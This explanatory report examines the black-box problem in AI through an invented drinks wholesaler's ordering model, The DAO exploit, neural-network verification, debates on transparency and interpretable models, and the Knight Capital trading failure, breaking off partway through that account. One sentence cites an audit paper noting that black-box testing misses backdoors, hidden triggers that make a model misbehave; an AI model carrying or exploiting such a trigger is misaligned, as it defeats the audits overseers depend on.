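# The black-box problem in AI: when a system's transactions depart from its code

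## What the black-box problem is and when a transaction departs from the code

A black box is a system that an observer knows only by its inputs and outputs. The term came into use among radar engineers in the Second World War, mostly as a convenience, since they could open an amplifier if they had to but usually had no need. AI systems are harder to inspect. Legge (2026), in an explainer for Stanford's business school, describes AI models whose inputs and outputs are visible while what happens between them "can be a mystery", and calls this the black box problem. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) adopts a stricter definition from Wadden, in which the problem occurs whenever the people concerned cannot understand the reasons for a system's decision because they cannot understand the system.

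Most systems that raise the problem today contain a learned model, which differs from ordinary program code. Program code consists of instructions that people wrote, or that coding tools wrote under their direction, and that people can read. If the instruction is "when fewer than 200 crates are left, order 300", anyone who knows the programming language can tell what will happen at 199 crates. A learned model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and contains no such instruction. It passes its inputs through successive layers of arithmetic with these numbers to produce an output, such as a risk score, a word or a quantity.

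Training sets a model's parameters. A training program feeds the model an example, compares the output with the right answer, and shifts the parameters slightly so that the error would have been smaller. It repeats this with a very large number of examples. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, cited in Scientific American, likens the model to a box with millions of knobs. People still choose the general design, the learning method and the data, but they do not usually choose the final parameter values. Zednik (2019) starts from this fact in *Solving the Black Box Problem*. Developers who did not set the values may not know what each contributes. Even when they can look the values up, the parameters interact in ways that make it almost impossible to predict how the model will turn a particular input into a particular output.

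A system is opaque to a person who cannot understand why it turns an input into an output. Zednik takes this idea from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who holds that a system is opaque only to a particular person at a particular time, because opacity is that person's lack of knowledge. Zednik illustrates this with an example from Tomsett and colleagues, a bank's model for estimating the risk of a loan. The teller has to know what goes in the income field, the engineer has to know which internal variables to change when the model does badly, and the regulator wants to know whether the bank is obeying anti-discrimination law. A printout of all the weights might help the engineer a little, but it wouldn't help the teller.

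A transaction is an act of the system that changes a record or an obligation outside it, such as an order, a payment, a loan decision or a database entry. A model's output is not yet a transaction, because a number in memory does not oblige anyone to do anything.

### The ordering program

Take an invented drinks wholesaler with a program that restocks her warehouse. Written code reads the stock levels and hands them to a learned model, along with recent sales and the time of year. The model returns a quantity. Written code then works out the price, fills in an order and sends it to the supplier. Before each restocking a member of staff approves the product and the supplier, though not the quantity, since the quantity is what the model is for. The wholesaler has written down three rules:

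- The program orders from approved suppliers only.
- No order exceeds 10,000 euros.
- Each approval covers one order.

These rules are the program's specification, which states which transactions the system must, may and must not make. People use the phrase "departs from the code" in different ways, and it has no standard definition. In this report, a divergence is an executed transaction that the specification forbids, or a required one that is missing. If the program buys 1,000 crates of lemonade in February at 9 euros a crate, the wholesaler may be furious, but the 9,000-euro order breaks none of her rules, so it is not a divergence. Without this restriction, any disappointing result could be called a malfunction, and nobody could count divergences. *Monitoring AI systems* (2022) likewise separates checking outputs against expectations, which is a technical operation, from supplying the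 expectations, which somebody outside the monitoring system has to do.

### The objection that computers only follow instructions

One objection is that a transaction can't depart from the code, because a computer carries out its instructions. If the program sent an order for 11,700 euros, then its instructions, given that day's inputs, were to send that order. On this view, anyone who says the transaction differed from the code is really complaining about the code.

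The objection is nearly right about machines, but it relies on one idea of what a program means, which James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, calls "naive functional meaning". On this view, a program means whatever happens when somebody runs it on a specific computer on a specific occasion (Grimmelmann 2023, *The Structure and Legal Interpretation of Computer Programs*). No gap can open between the program's meaning and its effect, because the two are the same by definition. Grimmelmann's counterexample is a cash machine with software that pays out 1,000 dollars to anyone who holds down the right six buttons. If the program means what it does, the slogan "code is law" becomes "bug is law", and people who drive around town emptying cash machines this way are entitled to the money.

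Grimmelmann describes two other meanings. A program's literal functional meaning is the effect it would have on a computer in good working order, so a hardware fault, such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory, doesn't change it. Its ordinary functional meaning is the effect it would have if it also had no bugs. Both meanings set a standard of correctness from outside the run, so a run can fail to meet it. In the case of the cosmic ray, the objection is false because the machine did not carry out its instructions. Such cases are rare. Departures more commonly arise at one of four points between what the wholesaler wants and what the supplier receives.

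Suppose she set the limit at 10,000 euros because she never wanted more than that at risk with one supplier in one day. One afternoon staff approve two restockings from the same brewery, and the program places two orders of 6,000 euros each. Both orders obey every rule, but her exposure is 12,000 euros. The specification failed to capture her intention, but there is no divergence, because the program followed the rules as written.

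Next a programmer turns the rule into code. The line that enforces the limit compares the price with 10,000 and ignores the currency. When a British supplier quotes 9,500 pounds, the order passes the check, and at 1.15 euros to the pound the wholesaler spends 10,925 euros. The gap is between the written rule and the code, and this time the order is a divergence. Anyone who reads that line with the rule beside it can find the mistake.

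The model introduces a different kind of gap, between the code and the behaviour that the model's learned parameters produce. Suppose the programmer never wrote a price check, because in half a year of trials the model had never returned a quantity costing more than 7,000 euros. Someone then retrains the model on newer sales data. The code hasn't changed, but in the first hot week of June the model returns 1,300 crates, which at 9 euros each cost 11,700 euros. A reader of the code would find an instruction to order the quantity that the model returns, but nothing about how large that quantity can get. The missing price check was a coding fault, and a single line fixes it. But the wholesaler mostly wants a sensible quantity, and nobody knows how to write a check for that, which is largely why she needs the model.

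The last gap lies between the decision and the transaction executed. The model returns 500 crates, the price is acceptable, and the code sends the order. The supplier's server accepts the order but is slow to confirm it, so the program sends it again. The wholesaler's system now shows one decision and one approval while the supplier has two orders, which breaks the third rule. The model played no part in this error. Ordinary software can fail badly without any machine learning, as the trading firm Knight Capital discovered in 2012.

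### The DAO

In all four examples, the order can be checked against a written rule. The hardest case for any definition of divergence had no such rule, and it involved real money.

The DAO was a kind of venture-capital fund that its investors ran through a smart contract, a program that carries out an agreement by moving the money itself. The program ran on Ethereum, a blockchain. A blockchain is a shared ledger; every participant can hold a full copy, and every participant's computer applies the same rules to each new entry. On 17 June 2016 somebody began to drain the fund. Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's best-known founder, explained the method the same day in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re: DAO Vulnerability* (2016). The contract had a "split" function that let an investor leave and take her share into a new "child DAO". The attacker called this function and then repeatedly called it again from inside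 the call, collecting ether (Ethereum's currency) many times in what counted as a single transaction. Buterin added that Ethereum itself was perfectly safe, and he was right, because Ethereum had worked as designed. Grimmelmann, in an earlier essay, put the loss at about 60 million dollars.

The code ran as written, on working computers, and no learned model was involved. The fund's legal terms seemed to leave little room for calling the withdrawal theft. They stated that if the code conflicted with the descriptions given to investors, "The DAO's code controls and sets forth all terms of The DAO Creation". An open letter signed "The Attacker", which the user substance investor (2016) forwarded to the mailing list nettime, quotes this clause at length. The letter describes the repeated withdrawal as a "feature" and claims 3,641,694 ether as a rightful reward for finding it. It may well be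 a joke; Gerard, in *The DAO*, calls it "probably just trolling". But the argument's merit doesn't depend on who wrote it, and a serious critic had already made much the same one.

*Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016), published on the blog Hacking, Distributed on the day of the attack, questioned whether it was a "hack" at all. The post argues that behaviour can only be called a bug or unwanted if there is a specification of what was wanted, and The DAO had no specification apart from its code, which contained hardly any comments. It also suggests that the label would not be applied consistently. If the attacker had lost money through a quirk of the contract, the developers would have kept it without a qualm and told him that this is how programmatic money works.

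By the definition of divergence above, the post is right. If the code is the whole specification, no transaction the code produces can violate the specification, so nothing went wrong when the fund was drained. Most people find that absurd, and Buterin (2016) explained why in *Thinking About Smart Contract Security*, two days after the attack. He wrote that theft and loss on a blockchain are by definition differences between implementation and intent. Without considering intent, we would have to count every theft as a donation. But he added that intent is very hard to write down. One might want a rule that nobody can just take 10,000 ether out of a DAO, but the members might have approved that payment for a service worth the money. Even if they did, it is hard to know whether someone gamed the vote. Buterin thought one could prove particular properties of a contract, such as that anyone who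 sends in one kind of token gets either the promised amount of another kind or a full refund, but he did not believe that anyone could prove "fairness".

The DAO is therefore the same kind of case as the brewery orders. In both, the written rule differed from what people intended, but in the DAO the code took the place of the written rule. Investors had expectations about who could withdraw what, but nobody wrote them down separately, and under the terms they had accepted, no document other than the code counted.

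One remedy was a hard fork, a change to Ethereum's rules that would move the money back. Wilcke (2016) wrote for the Ethereum Foundation, in *To fork or not to fork*, that neither the foundation nor any other single entity could make that decision, and turned to the community. The fork went ahead on 20 July. Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that an "irregular state change" at block 1,920,000 moved about 12 million ether into a contract from which investors could recover their share, and that roughly 85 per cent of miners (the participants whose computers add new blocks) went along. A minority refused and carried on with the old ledger, which they named Ethereum Classic, so the attacker's withdrawals still stand on that chain.

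### Who settles what a program means

Grimmelmann (2019), in *All smart contracts are ambiguous*, uses this history to argue more generally that the meaning of a program depends on people. Enthusiasts for smart contracts say that legal contracts are ambiguous because the meaning of natural language depends on how people use words, whereas the meaning of a program is a technical fact. Grimmelmann agrees that it is a technical fact, but he argues that no program can fix the meaning of its own symbols. Something outside the program has to fix it, such as a reference manual, a mathematical definition of the language or a standard piece of software that runs it. Each of these has authority only because a community of programmers has agreed to accept it.

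His examples come from the programming language Python. In version 2.7.15, 3/2 equals 1 because the slash stands for whole-number division. In version 3.7.1, it equals 1.5. For zero to the power of zero, Python returns 1 with integers and an error with decimals, and mathematicians also disagree about the answer. If the wholesaler's code divides crates by pallets, upgrading Python could change what she orders even if her program stays the same.

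Agreement holds a blockchain together, so a change in that agreement can change everything at once. Grimmelmann compares the occasional sudden changes in blockchain languages to earthquakes, in contrast to the drift of natural languages. The DAO's terms placed the contract on "the Ethereum blockchain". When the lawyers drafted that phrase, it referred to a single blockchain. After July 2016, it could refer to either of two, which had incompatible records of what had happened to the money.

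People who reject this line of thought hold that "code is law", and the Ethereum Classic Declaration of Independence states their case. Ethereum had promised applications that run exactly as programmed, without fraud, censorship or interference. The declaration admits that rescuing The DAO's investors felt right at first, but argues that it let some people's sense of justice cancel valid transactions. A worldwide community with different laws and customs, it argues, has no agreed standard of what is right, and if the ledger can change once, every entry in it is open to doubt. Todd, in *The Ethereum DAO Bailout Needs A Coin Vote*, also thought the fork was a very bad idea that fell far short of the "Unstoppable Code" The DAO had advertised.

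This is a good argument about what people should agree to. Predictability is worth a lot, and a party who can appeal to unwritten intentions after losing money has an escape that the other party did not agree to. The argument is weaker as a reply to Grimmelmann, because the declaration itself permits forks that fix bugs and vulnerabilities in the underlying protocol. To recognise such a bug, the supporters of Ethereum Classic need some idea of correct behaviour other than whatever the code does. They accept such a standard for the platform but not for the contracts that run on it, and they had to agree on where to draw that line.

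Grimmelmann's point also has limits. He says that, relative to a given implementation, a program has a far more definite meaning than a typical phrase in a contract. The wholesaler and her programmer are not going to disagree about the semantics of Python. The practical consequences for her are modest. Her records need to show which version of everything was running, and her rules need to be written down outside the code before any money is in dispute.

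### Does opacity lead to divergence?

None of The DAO's trouble came from a learned model. Yet people who worry about black boxes usually have a stronger thought in mind than that programs sometimes surprise their owners. They think that a system nobody understands will, for that reason, end up doing things it should not. Set out in steps, the argument goes something like this:

1. Training sets a model's parameters, and people do not choose their values.
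2. Neither the program code nor a list of the parameters lets a person work out what the model will return for inputs in general.
3. Testing cannot make up for this, because there are far too many possible inputs.
4. So nobody can rule out in advance that some input will lead to a transaction the specification forbids.
5. A system in use meets inputs that nobody tested, and written code turns the model's outputs into transactions.
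6. So, sooner or later, the system will make a divergent transaction.

Hardly anyone disputes the first step. The second is Zednik's point about interacting parameters. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues for the third, on the grounds that evaluators who see only inputs and outputs face an intractable number of cases. It also argues that their methods have proved unreliable at detecting failures that typical test sets miss, including backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. The fifth step is weaker than it looks, because the written code need not pass on whatever the model returns. The wholesaler can put a price check between the model and the order, and as long as the check is sound, no quantity the model returns will break her second rule.

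The main gap in the argument is its last step, which infers that the system will produce a forbidden output from the fact that people don't know enough to rule one out. That inference also requires that such outputs exist and that the system will meet the inputs that produce them. Both may often be true, but neither follows from the system's opacity.

The argument contains two implicit claims that need different evidence: that opacity causes divergence, and that opacity only stops people from foreseeing and finding divergence.

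A thought experiment counts against the causal claim. Two wholesalers have identical copies of one model. Nobody at the first firm knows how it works, while an engineer at the second understands it completely. Given the same stock levels, both copies return the same quantities. If opacity is a person's lack of knowledge, as Humphreys and Zednik have it, then replacing that person cannot change the model's output.

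Defenders of the causal claim can answer that the experiment stops too early. The patient engineer will see and repair the fault that produces 1,300 crates in a hot week, while the other firm's copy will keep the fault until it does damage. Zednik notes that engineers facing an opaque system may be unable to intervene quickly and systematically to improve it. Opacity then causes divergence by keeping people from preventing it. Defenders might also say that opacity and divergence have a common origin. Machine learning is useful because it finds subtle solutions that no programmer would have thought of, and such solutions are both hard to understand and apt to do unexpected things. But in that case opacity is a symptom, and removing it might not change the unexpected behaviour.

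The weaker claim has more support. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* reports the view that opacity makes it harder to assess risks beforehand, and a further concern that users cannot spot bias or spurious reasoning in systems they do not understand. But a divergence that is hard to foresee may still be easy to find afterward. The order for 11,700 euros is recorded in the wholesaler's accounts, and anyone can find it by comparing two numbers, without understanding the model. The same is true of an order to an unapproved supplier or a second order on one approval. Opacity hides a divergence after the fact mainly when the rule concerns the reasons for a decision. For example, if a bank's specification forbids counting an applicant's ethnicity against her, a refused loan does not by itself show whether the model did so.

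Kroll goes further in *The fallacy of inscrutability*. He argues that people can always understand a software system at a higher level, through its design and purpose and through its inputs, outputs and outcomes. When a system looks like a black box, he says, it is often because somebody powerful has made it one. People can give a complete account of what the ordering program has done, but not of everything it might do. This difference partly resolves the apparent conflict between Kroll's view and the audit paper's point about intractable numbers of inputs, and the argument from opacity depends on it.

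The DAO is a difficult case for both sides. Its code was public and contained no learned parameters, so the inscrutability of trained models is clearly not necessary for an outcome that horrifies investors. But according to Hacking, Distributed, the designer of the contract's programming language had reviewed the code, and the attacker still understood it better. By Humphreys's definition, the contract was opaque to its reviewer, and a defender of the causal claim could cite this as evidence. However, "opacity" would then cover every bug that anyone overlooked, and the claim would mean only that people do not prevent what they have not noticed.

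An experiment could in principle distinguish between the two versions. It would replace the wholesaler's model with a readable one of equal accuracy, keep everything else the same, and allow no repairs. If the number of forbidden orders fell, that would mean something about opaque models had been producing them. If the number stayed the same and staff just saw them coming sooner, opacity had only been hiding them.

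## Why a model's behaviour cannot be read from its code

Suppose the wholesaler's model were about as small as a neural network can be. It has two inputs: s is 1 if stock is short, d is 1 if the supplier is offering a discount, and otherwise each is 0. From these it computes how many pallets to order:

pallets = 4 · max(0, s + d) − 8 · max(0, s + d − 1)

The function max(0, x) leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Engineers call it a ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, and many far larger networks use it. This network has two such units, and anyone can work out all four cases by hand.

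| Stock short (s) | Discount (d) | First unit | Second unit | Pallets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The order is four pallets when exactly one condition holds and none when both do. A shortage or a discount raises the order on its own, but cuts it by four pallets when the other condition already holds, so the effect of a discount depends on the stock. This odd rule is easy to miss in the formula because both inputs enter both units with a weight of +1, and a hasty reader would conclude that each always raises the order.

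The kink in max(0, x) makes this possible. Without it the formula would be a weighted sum, so if a shortage and a discount each added four pallets on their own, the two together would have to add eight. People can read a weighted sum one weight at a time, but they can't read this network that way because the second unit contributes nothing until both conditions hold.

The program code for the network might look like this:

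```
def pallets(s, d, w):
    first  = max(0, w[0]*s + w[1]*d + w[2])
    second = max(0, w[3]*s + w[4]*d + w[5])
    return w[6]*first + w[7]*second
```

The eight numbers in w come from a separate file that training produced: 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, −1, 4, −8. If the last one changes from −8 to 0, the order for a shortage with a discount goes from no pallets to eight, without any change to the code. With eight other numbers and two other inputs, the same lines could score loan applications. A reviewer who reads only the code cannot tell these systems apart.

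### What scale adds

For a network this small, giving the reviewer the weights file as well solves the problem. The reviewer can then fill in the table and see the odd result in the last row, but this stops working as networks grow.

One reason is the number of possible interactions. Among 20 yes-or-no inputs, there are 190 pairs that could interact as shortage and discount do, and 1,140 triples. Training may build in any of these interactions without anyone asking for it. Units also feed other units through many layers, so the effect of one weight depends on which units the current input has switched on. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, points out that a person with the input and the weights could still trace the responses of thousands of units and so predict how a network will classify an image. But the trace would not show why the network got the image right,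 or how much each unit contributed. Each image would also need its own trace.

A single unit often doesn't stand for a single concept, such as hot weather or public holidays. Suppose a unit has the value h − p, where h is 1 in a heatwave, p is 1 before a public holiday, and each is 0 otherwise. The next layer can recover the heatwave as max(0, h − p) and the holiday as max(0, p − h), so one unit carries two concepts. This works unless a heatwave and a holiday coincide. Then the unit's value is 0, as on an ordinary day, and the network loses both facts when a drinks wholesaler can expect unusually high demand.

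In what researchers call superposition, a network represents more concepts than it has units by letting concepts share units. Training can favour this because units are limited and the concepts that share a unit rarely occur together, so occasional errors hurt performance less than leaving a concept out. In large networks, a concept may be spread over many units, each of which also helps represent many other concepts. Zednik reports that many deep networks learn representations of abstract properties that do not map neatly onto individual parameter values. He thinks these representations are arguably far more relevant to explaining the system than the weights are. Researchers who study model internals have had partial success in recovering such representations.

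If nobody can read a model's weights, testing every combination of inputs is practical only when there are few inputs. With 20 yes-or-no inputs there are 1,048,576 cases, and a computer that runs a million a second finishes in about a second. With 50 there are about 10<sup>15</sup> cases, and the same computer needs roughly 36 years. Real inputs such as prices and stock levels take many more than two values, so the number of cases grows even faster.

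Testing a sample takes less work than testing every case, but it can miss many failures. If a million randomly chosen cases all pass, we can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about three cases in a million fail. Out of 10<sup>15</sup> cases, that could still mean some three billion failures. The warehouse's inputs also do not occur at random. A hot week in June shifts sales, stock and prices all at once, and may produce a combination that the sample missed.

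### Proving instead of testing

Formal verification aims to prove mathematically that a property holds for every input in some range, without trying the inputs one by one. The two-input network is small enough to show how this works. The inputs s and d can now take any value from 0 to 1, to reflect how short the stock is and how large the discount is. The property to prove is that the order never exceeds four pallets.

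A verifier first calculates that the first unit lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the order is at most 4 · 2 − 8 · 0 = 8. This bound is too loose to help because it pairs the first unit's highest value with the second unit's lowest, and the two never occur together. The verifier therefore considers two cases. If s + d is at most 1, the second unit is 0 and the order is 4(s + d), which is at most 4. If s + d is more than 1, the order simplifies to 8 − 4(s + d), which is less than 4. The property holds in both cases, which proves it for infinitely many inputs.

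Splitting is the slow step because every unit that could be either on or off may double the number of cases. A network with 300 such units could in principle require 2<sup>300</sup> cases, a number with 91 digits. Good tools discard most cases early by finding tighter bounds. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the best-performing tools combine bounding and splitting in this way on graphics processors.

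There is also reason to doubt that any cleverer method will be fast on every network. One set of problems in the contest consists of 3-SAT logic puzzles rewritten as networks with a single hidden layer. Solving a 3-SAT puzzle means working out whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every condition in a list. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT puzzle. Nobody has found a method that is, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

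In practice the tools do better than the worst case suggests. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or about 94 per cent. It proved the property in 1,982 of them and found an input that violated it in the other 1,182. The competition is also growing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports seven ranked tools and 16 sets of problems in the main track; a year later there were 13 tools and 24 sets.

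That 94 per cent covers only problems that people proposed with these tools in mind, often with limits of a minute or two, so it is not a success rate for networks in general. The sizes of the networks are more informative. The largest that Ladner and colleagues list, an image classifier called VGGNet-16, has 138 million parameters and was also among the problems in 2025. Some of the properties to be proved about it concern a change to a single pixel, others a slight change to all 150,528 pixel values. Each network in a well-known set of 45 for avoiding aircraft collisions has about 13,000 parameters and only five inputs, yet the original proofs took anything from seconds to days, and some never finished. The contest's dedicated set for transformers, the design behind today's language models, has just two image models, with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. The proposers had cut down the layers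 because full-sized ones are so hard to verify. Commercial language models commonly have billions of parameters, more than ten thousand times as many.

Verification can run out of time even on networks trained to be easy to verify. For one set of problems, Kaulen ran the winning tool on six image classifiers with 10,000 properties each and allowed 1,000 seconds per property. The tool ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000. Each property was only that no slight change to the pixels of one particular picture alters its label, so proving it for many pictures does not prove it for others.

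The verifiers are programs too, and they have bugs. The organisers counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner. They want every tool to eventually output a proof that a separate program can check.

The wholesaler's model may well be small enough to verify, but she should think about which properties are worth the effort. A one-line price check can enforce her 10,000-euro limit without a proof. No check on a single order can enforce a rule such as "a shortage never makes the order smaller", because the rule compares two orders. One group of contest problems includes a similar requirement for networks that estimate the size of database results: a larger input must give a larger output. The two-input network fails the wholesaler's version, since with a discount on, a shortage takes the order from four pallets to none. A verifier would find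 this failure at once, but somebody would have to run it again after each retraining.

### What publishing the source code would supply

People who object to a black box often demand its source code. How much the code would help depends on why the system is opaque to them. In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell identified three sources of opacity, which *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) summarises as corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and scale and complexity. In a passage that Creel quotes, Burrell traces the third to a mismatch between machine learning's mathematical optimisation over very many dimensions and the way people reason.

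A firm can publish all its code and still keep the weights and the training data secret. A shopkeeper who can't program can't read the published code, though she can hire someone who can. Burrell's third source of opacity remains even for an expert who has the code, the weights and plenty of time.

Creel asks what people can fail to understand about a system even when they have the skill and access to examine it. She distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which the system turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, including the hardware and the data. She argues that each can occur without the others.

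Structural transparency is the kind that code seems most likely to provide, but Creel insists that being able to read the code is not enough even for that. One must also understand how the parts together produce the result. Her evidence comes from the Dark Energy Survey, whose scientists ran the same calculation through two standard cosmology packages, CLASS and CAMB, and compared the outputs. The comparison uncovered coding errors that the field had not known about, even though neither package is a neural network and cosmologists could have read the code at any time.

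For functional transparency, the answer depends on which algorithm one means. Creel notes that a machine-learning system has at least two, the one that does the learning and the one that results from it. Published code reveals the learning method but not what the model learned, and Creel concludes that people who understand the learning method and can trace the weights still lack functional transparency. *Can Machine Learning Provide Understanding?* applies her scheme less strictly. It discusses two programs that cosmologists use, and holds that functional transparency requires only knowing that one uses Gaussian processes, a statistical method, and the other a neural network. By that standard, the wholesaler has functional transparency as soon as someone tells her that her system is a neural network. That standard seems too weak, because she would know what family of algorithm she owns but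 not that it orders nothing when stock is short and beer is on offer.

Code is usually easier to understand than learned weights, but it can also obscure the algorithm it carries out. In genetic programming, a computer generates many candidate programs, keeps those that do best on a task, and recombines and mutates their parts. Anyone can open the resulting code, but Creel says it is often so long and unintuitive that people struggle to identify the algorithm. Large climate models become similarly hard to understand after people spend years adding local patches because they make the model work.

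Source code alone cannot provide run transparency. Creel's example is the risk score that some American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Such scores often count previous arrests, so if police arrest one racial group more readily for the same conduct, the data brings that bias into the score. Neither the algorithm nor the code would show this bias. For the ordering program, the particular run includes the weights file in use that day, the stock levels the program received, and the machine it ran on, since the same weights can give slightly different numbers on different hardware.

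### Whether anyone needs to look inside

Kroll thinks this line of inquiry concentrates on the wrong thing. He concedes that learned models are generally hard to understand as mechanisms, but denies that people usually need to understand them that way. Somebody decided that the system was fit for its purpose, and others can examine the reasons for that decision. If there were none, he would call the result malpractice by the people in charge rather than attribute it to the model's inscrutability. He gives the example of a credit model that learns to favour well-dressed borrowers. The correlation with income may be strong, but nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy, so a critical review should reject the model. *Transparency as design publicity* takes up his criticism and proposes explaining algorithms to the public through their design, because the public needs to judge whether using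 them is justified.

The clothing example works if "quality of clothing" is a column in the data. If the lender's model instead receives a photograph or a list of purchases, the design documents may never mention clothes, and reviewers would have to discover that the model relies on clothing. Kroll would recommend careful experiments and, better still, a design that leaves less to discover. He points to aviation, where engineers start from properties that must always hold. If a pilot's control must always move the wing surface, they fit several actuators so that the control still works when one fails. The wholesaler's price check follows the same approach.

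On Zednik's view, this may be enough for the wholesaler, who wants her limit kept, but not for the engineer who has to repair the model. Zednik adds that when Humphreys calls some systems impossible for a person to know, he means impossible in practice, given limited time, money and computing power. Better techniques can therefore reduce opacity. The dispute between Kroll and those who call models inscrutable is partly about which of these jobs counts as understanding the system.

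Doboszewski and Elder defend a position close to Kroll's, using a case that looks unfavourable to it. Astronomers image black holes by combining signals from a few radio telescopes scattered over the Earth. The data are so sparse that very different images fit them, and nobody can check the result by observing the black hole up close. Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers can still establish that an opaque method is reliable without examining its inner workings, provided that other methods independently check its results. Where such checks exist, they see little need to push for explainable models.

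That condition is hard to meet. The wholesaler's model passed six months of trials, but someone then retrained it, so its record was good evidence only about the old weights and the weather during the trials. Creel describes another setting where the checks would be hard to get. At the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, automatic sorting keeps about 100 of the 600 million collisions detected each second, and physicists have considered using deep learning to choose them. Unless someone saved a sample of the rejected collisions, no one could check whether the model had discarded the interesting ones, a prospect some physicists have called "a nightmare".

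### Accuracy and interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that for high-stakes decisions, people should use models that are interpretable to begin with, such as short lists of rules, instead of trying to explain black boxes afterwards. The usual objection is that interpretable models are less accurate.

The objection must be right in one sense, because interpretable models are a subset of all models, so the best of them cannot beat the best model of any kind. But that doesn't show how large the gap is, or that a developer would find the better model.

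*Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* states the common view that choosing a method involves trade-offs between interpretability and accuracy, but notes that many decision systems use decision trees and other simple models anyway. Creel likewise says that the features that distinguish modern deep networks from simpler, earlier networks increase both performance and opacity. Neither source gives measurements to support its claim.

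The results for Kaulen's six classifiers show how easily a tool can verify a model, which is not the same as how easily a person can read it. Widening one network raised its accuracy from 83.54 to 85.37 per cent, but it also raised the number of properties on which the verifier ran out of time from 658 to 1,433 out of 10,000. The share of pictures that the network classified correctly and the verifier could certify fell from 66 to 60 per cent. In another pair of networks, which had to withstand larger changes to the pixels, widening made almost no difference to the timeouts (134 and 132). A gain in accuracy therefore sometimes comes with a large loss of verifiability, but the size of the loss varies.

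Rudin calls the trade-off a myth, at least for data arranged in meaningful columns, where she says simple and complex models often perform about equally well. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate the likelihood of reoffending. A short list of rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately. This is a strong argument against buying COMPAS, but weaker evidence about complex models in general. As Doboszewski and Elder note from Rudin's paper, COMPAS is a black box because it is a trade secret, and its documentation suggests that it is not especially complex. Matching its accuracy therefore doesn't show that a readable model can match a deep network. Rudin's claim also doesn't apply directly to photographs or speech, where a single pixel or sound sample means nothing by itself.

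Accuracy on a test set is also not enough to make a model useful, because people may refuse to use a model they cannot understand. Creel reports that doctors decline to use opaque diagnostic tools even when studies have shown that the tools reduce error.

The wholesaler's data are stock levels, prices, past sales and the time of year, the kind of data Rudin has in mind. The wholesaler could have both kinds of model trained on the same records and compare how many crates are spoiled or missing under each. A readable rule could replace the two-input network with no extra losses, because one sentence gives the same answer in all four cases: order four pallets if stock is short or there is a discount, but none if both are true. Anyone at the warehouse who read that sentence would ask why the program orders nothing when stock is short and the beer is discounted.

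## Divergence from faults in building and running the software

When an order breaks one of the wholesaler's rules, it is usually better to investigate the learned model last, even though she will probably suspect it first because it is the part nobody understands. Ordinary software faults can produce the same bad order, and an investigator can check for them by comparing files, counting messages or rerunning a single step.

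The price check that ignores the currency makes the same mistake whenever the same condition arises, so the bad orders all went to suppliers who quote in pounds. To confirm the fault, a programmer disconnects the model and runs the price check alone on the recorded quote of 9,500 pounds. If the check accepts the quote, she has found the error. If the check rejects it, the code she tested may not be the code that placed the order.

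### Knight Capital

A difference of that kind cost the stockbroker Knight Capital more than 460 million dollars on 1 August 2012. Knight then accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. The main account of what happened is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the American securities regulator. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

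The trouble arose in SMARS, a program that took customers' orders ("parent" orders) and sent one or more smaller "child" orders to the exchanges to fill them. SMARS had once used a function called Power Peg, in which a counter added up the shares traded for each parent order and stopped the child orders once the parent was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, anything that called Power Peg would send child orders with nothing to stop them once the parent was filled.

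Nothing called Power Peg for seven years. Then the New York Stock Exchange announced a new programme for small investors' orders, to begin on 1 August 2012, and Knight wrote code to take part. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no marker that told SMARS which function to run. Staff began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed the omission.

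At about 8.01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent Knight staff 97 of them before the market opened at 9.30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff did not generally read them, and nobody acted on them.

After the opening, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders had been filled, but that information never reached SMARS, which kept sending child orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to millions of child orders and 4 million executions, or nearly 19,000 executions per customer order. The executions covered more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about 3.5 billion dollars of unwanted shares and had sold about 3.15 billion dollars of shares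 it did not own.

While the orders went out, Knight's engineers looked for the cause and removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. It is usually reasonable to suspect the latest change, but incoming orders still carried the flag, so Power Peg started on those servers too.

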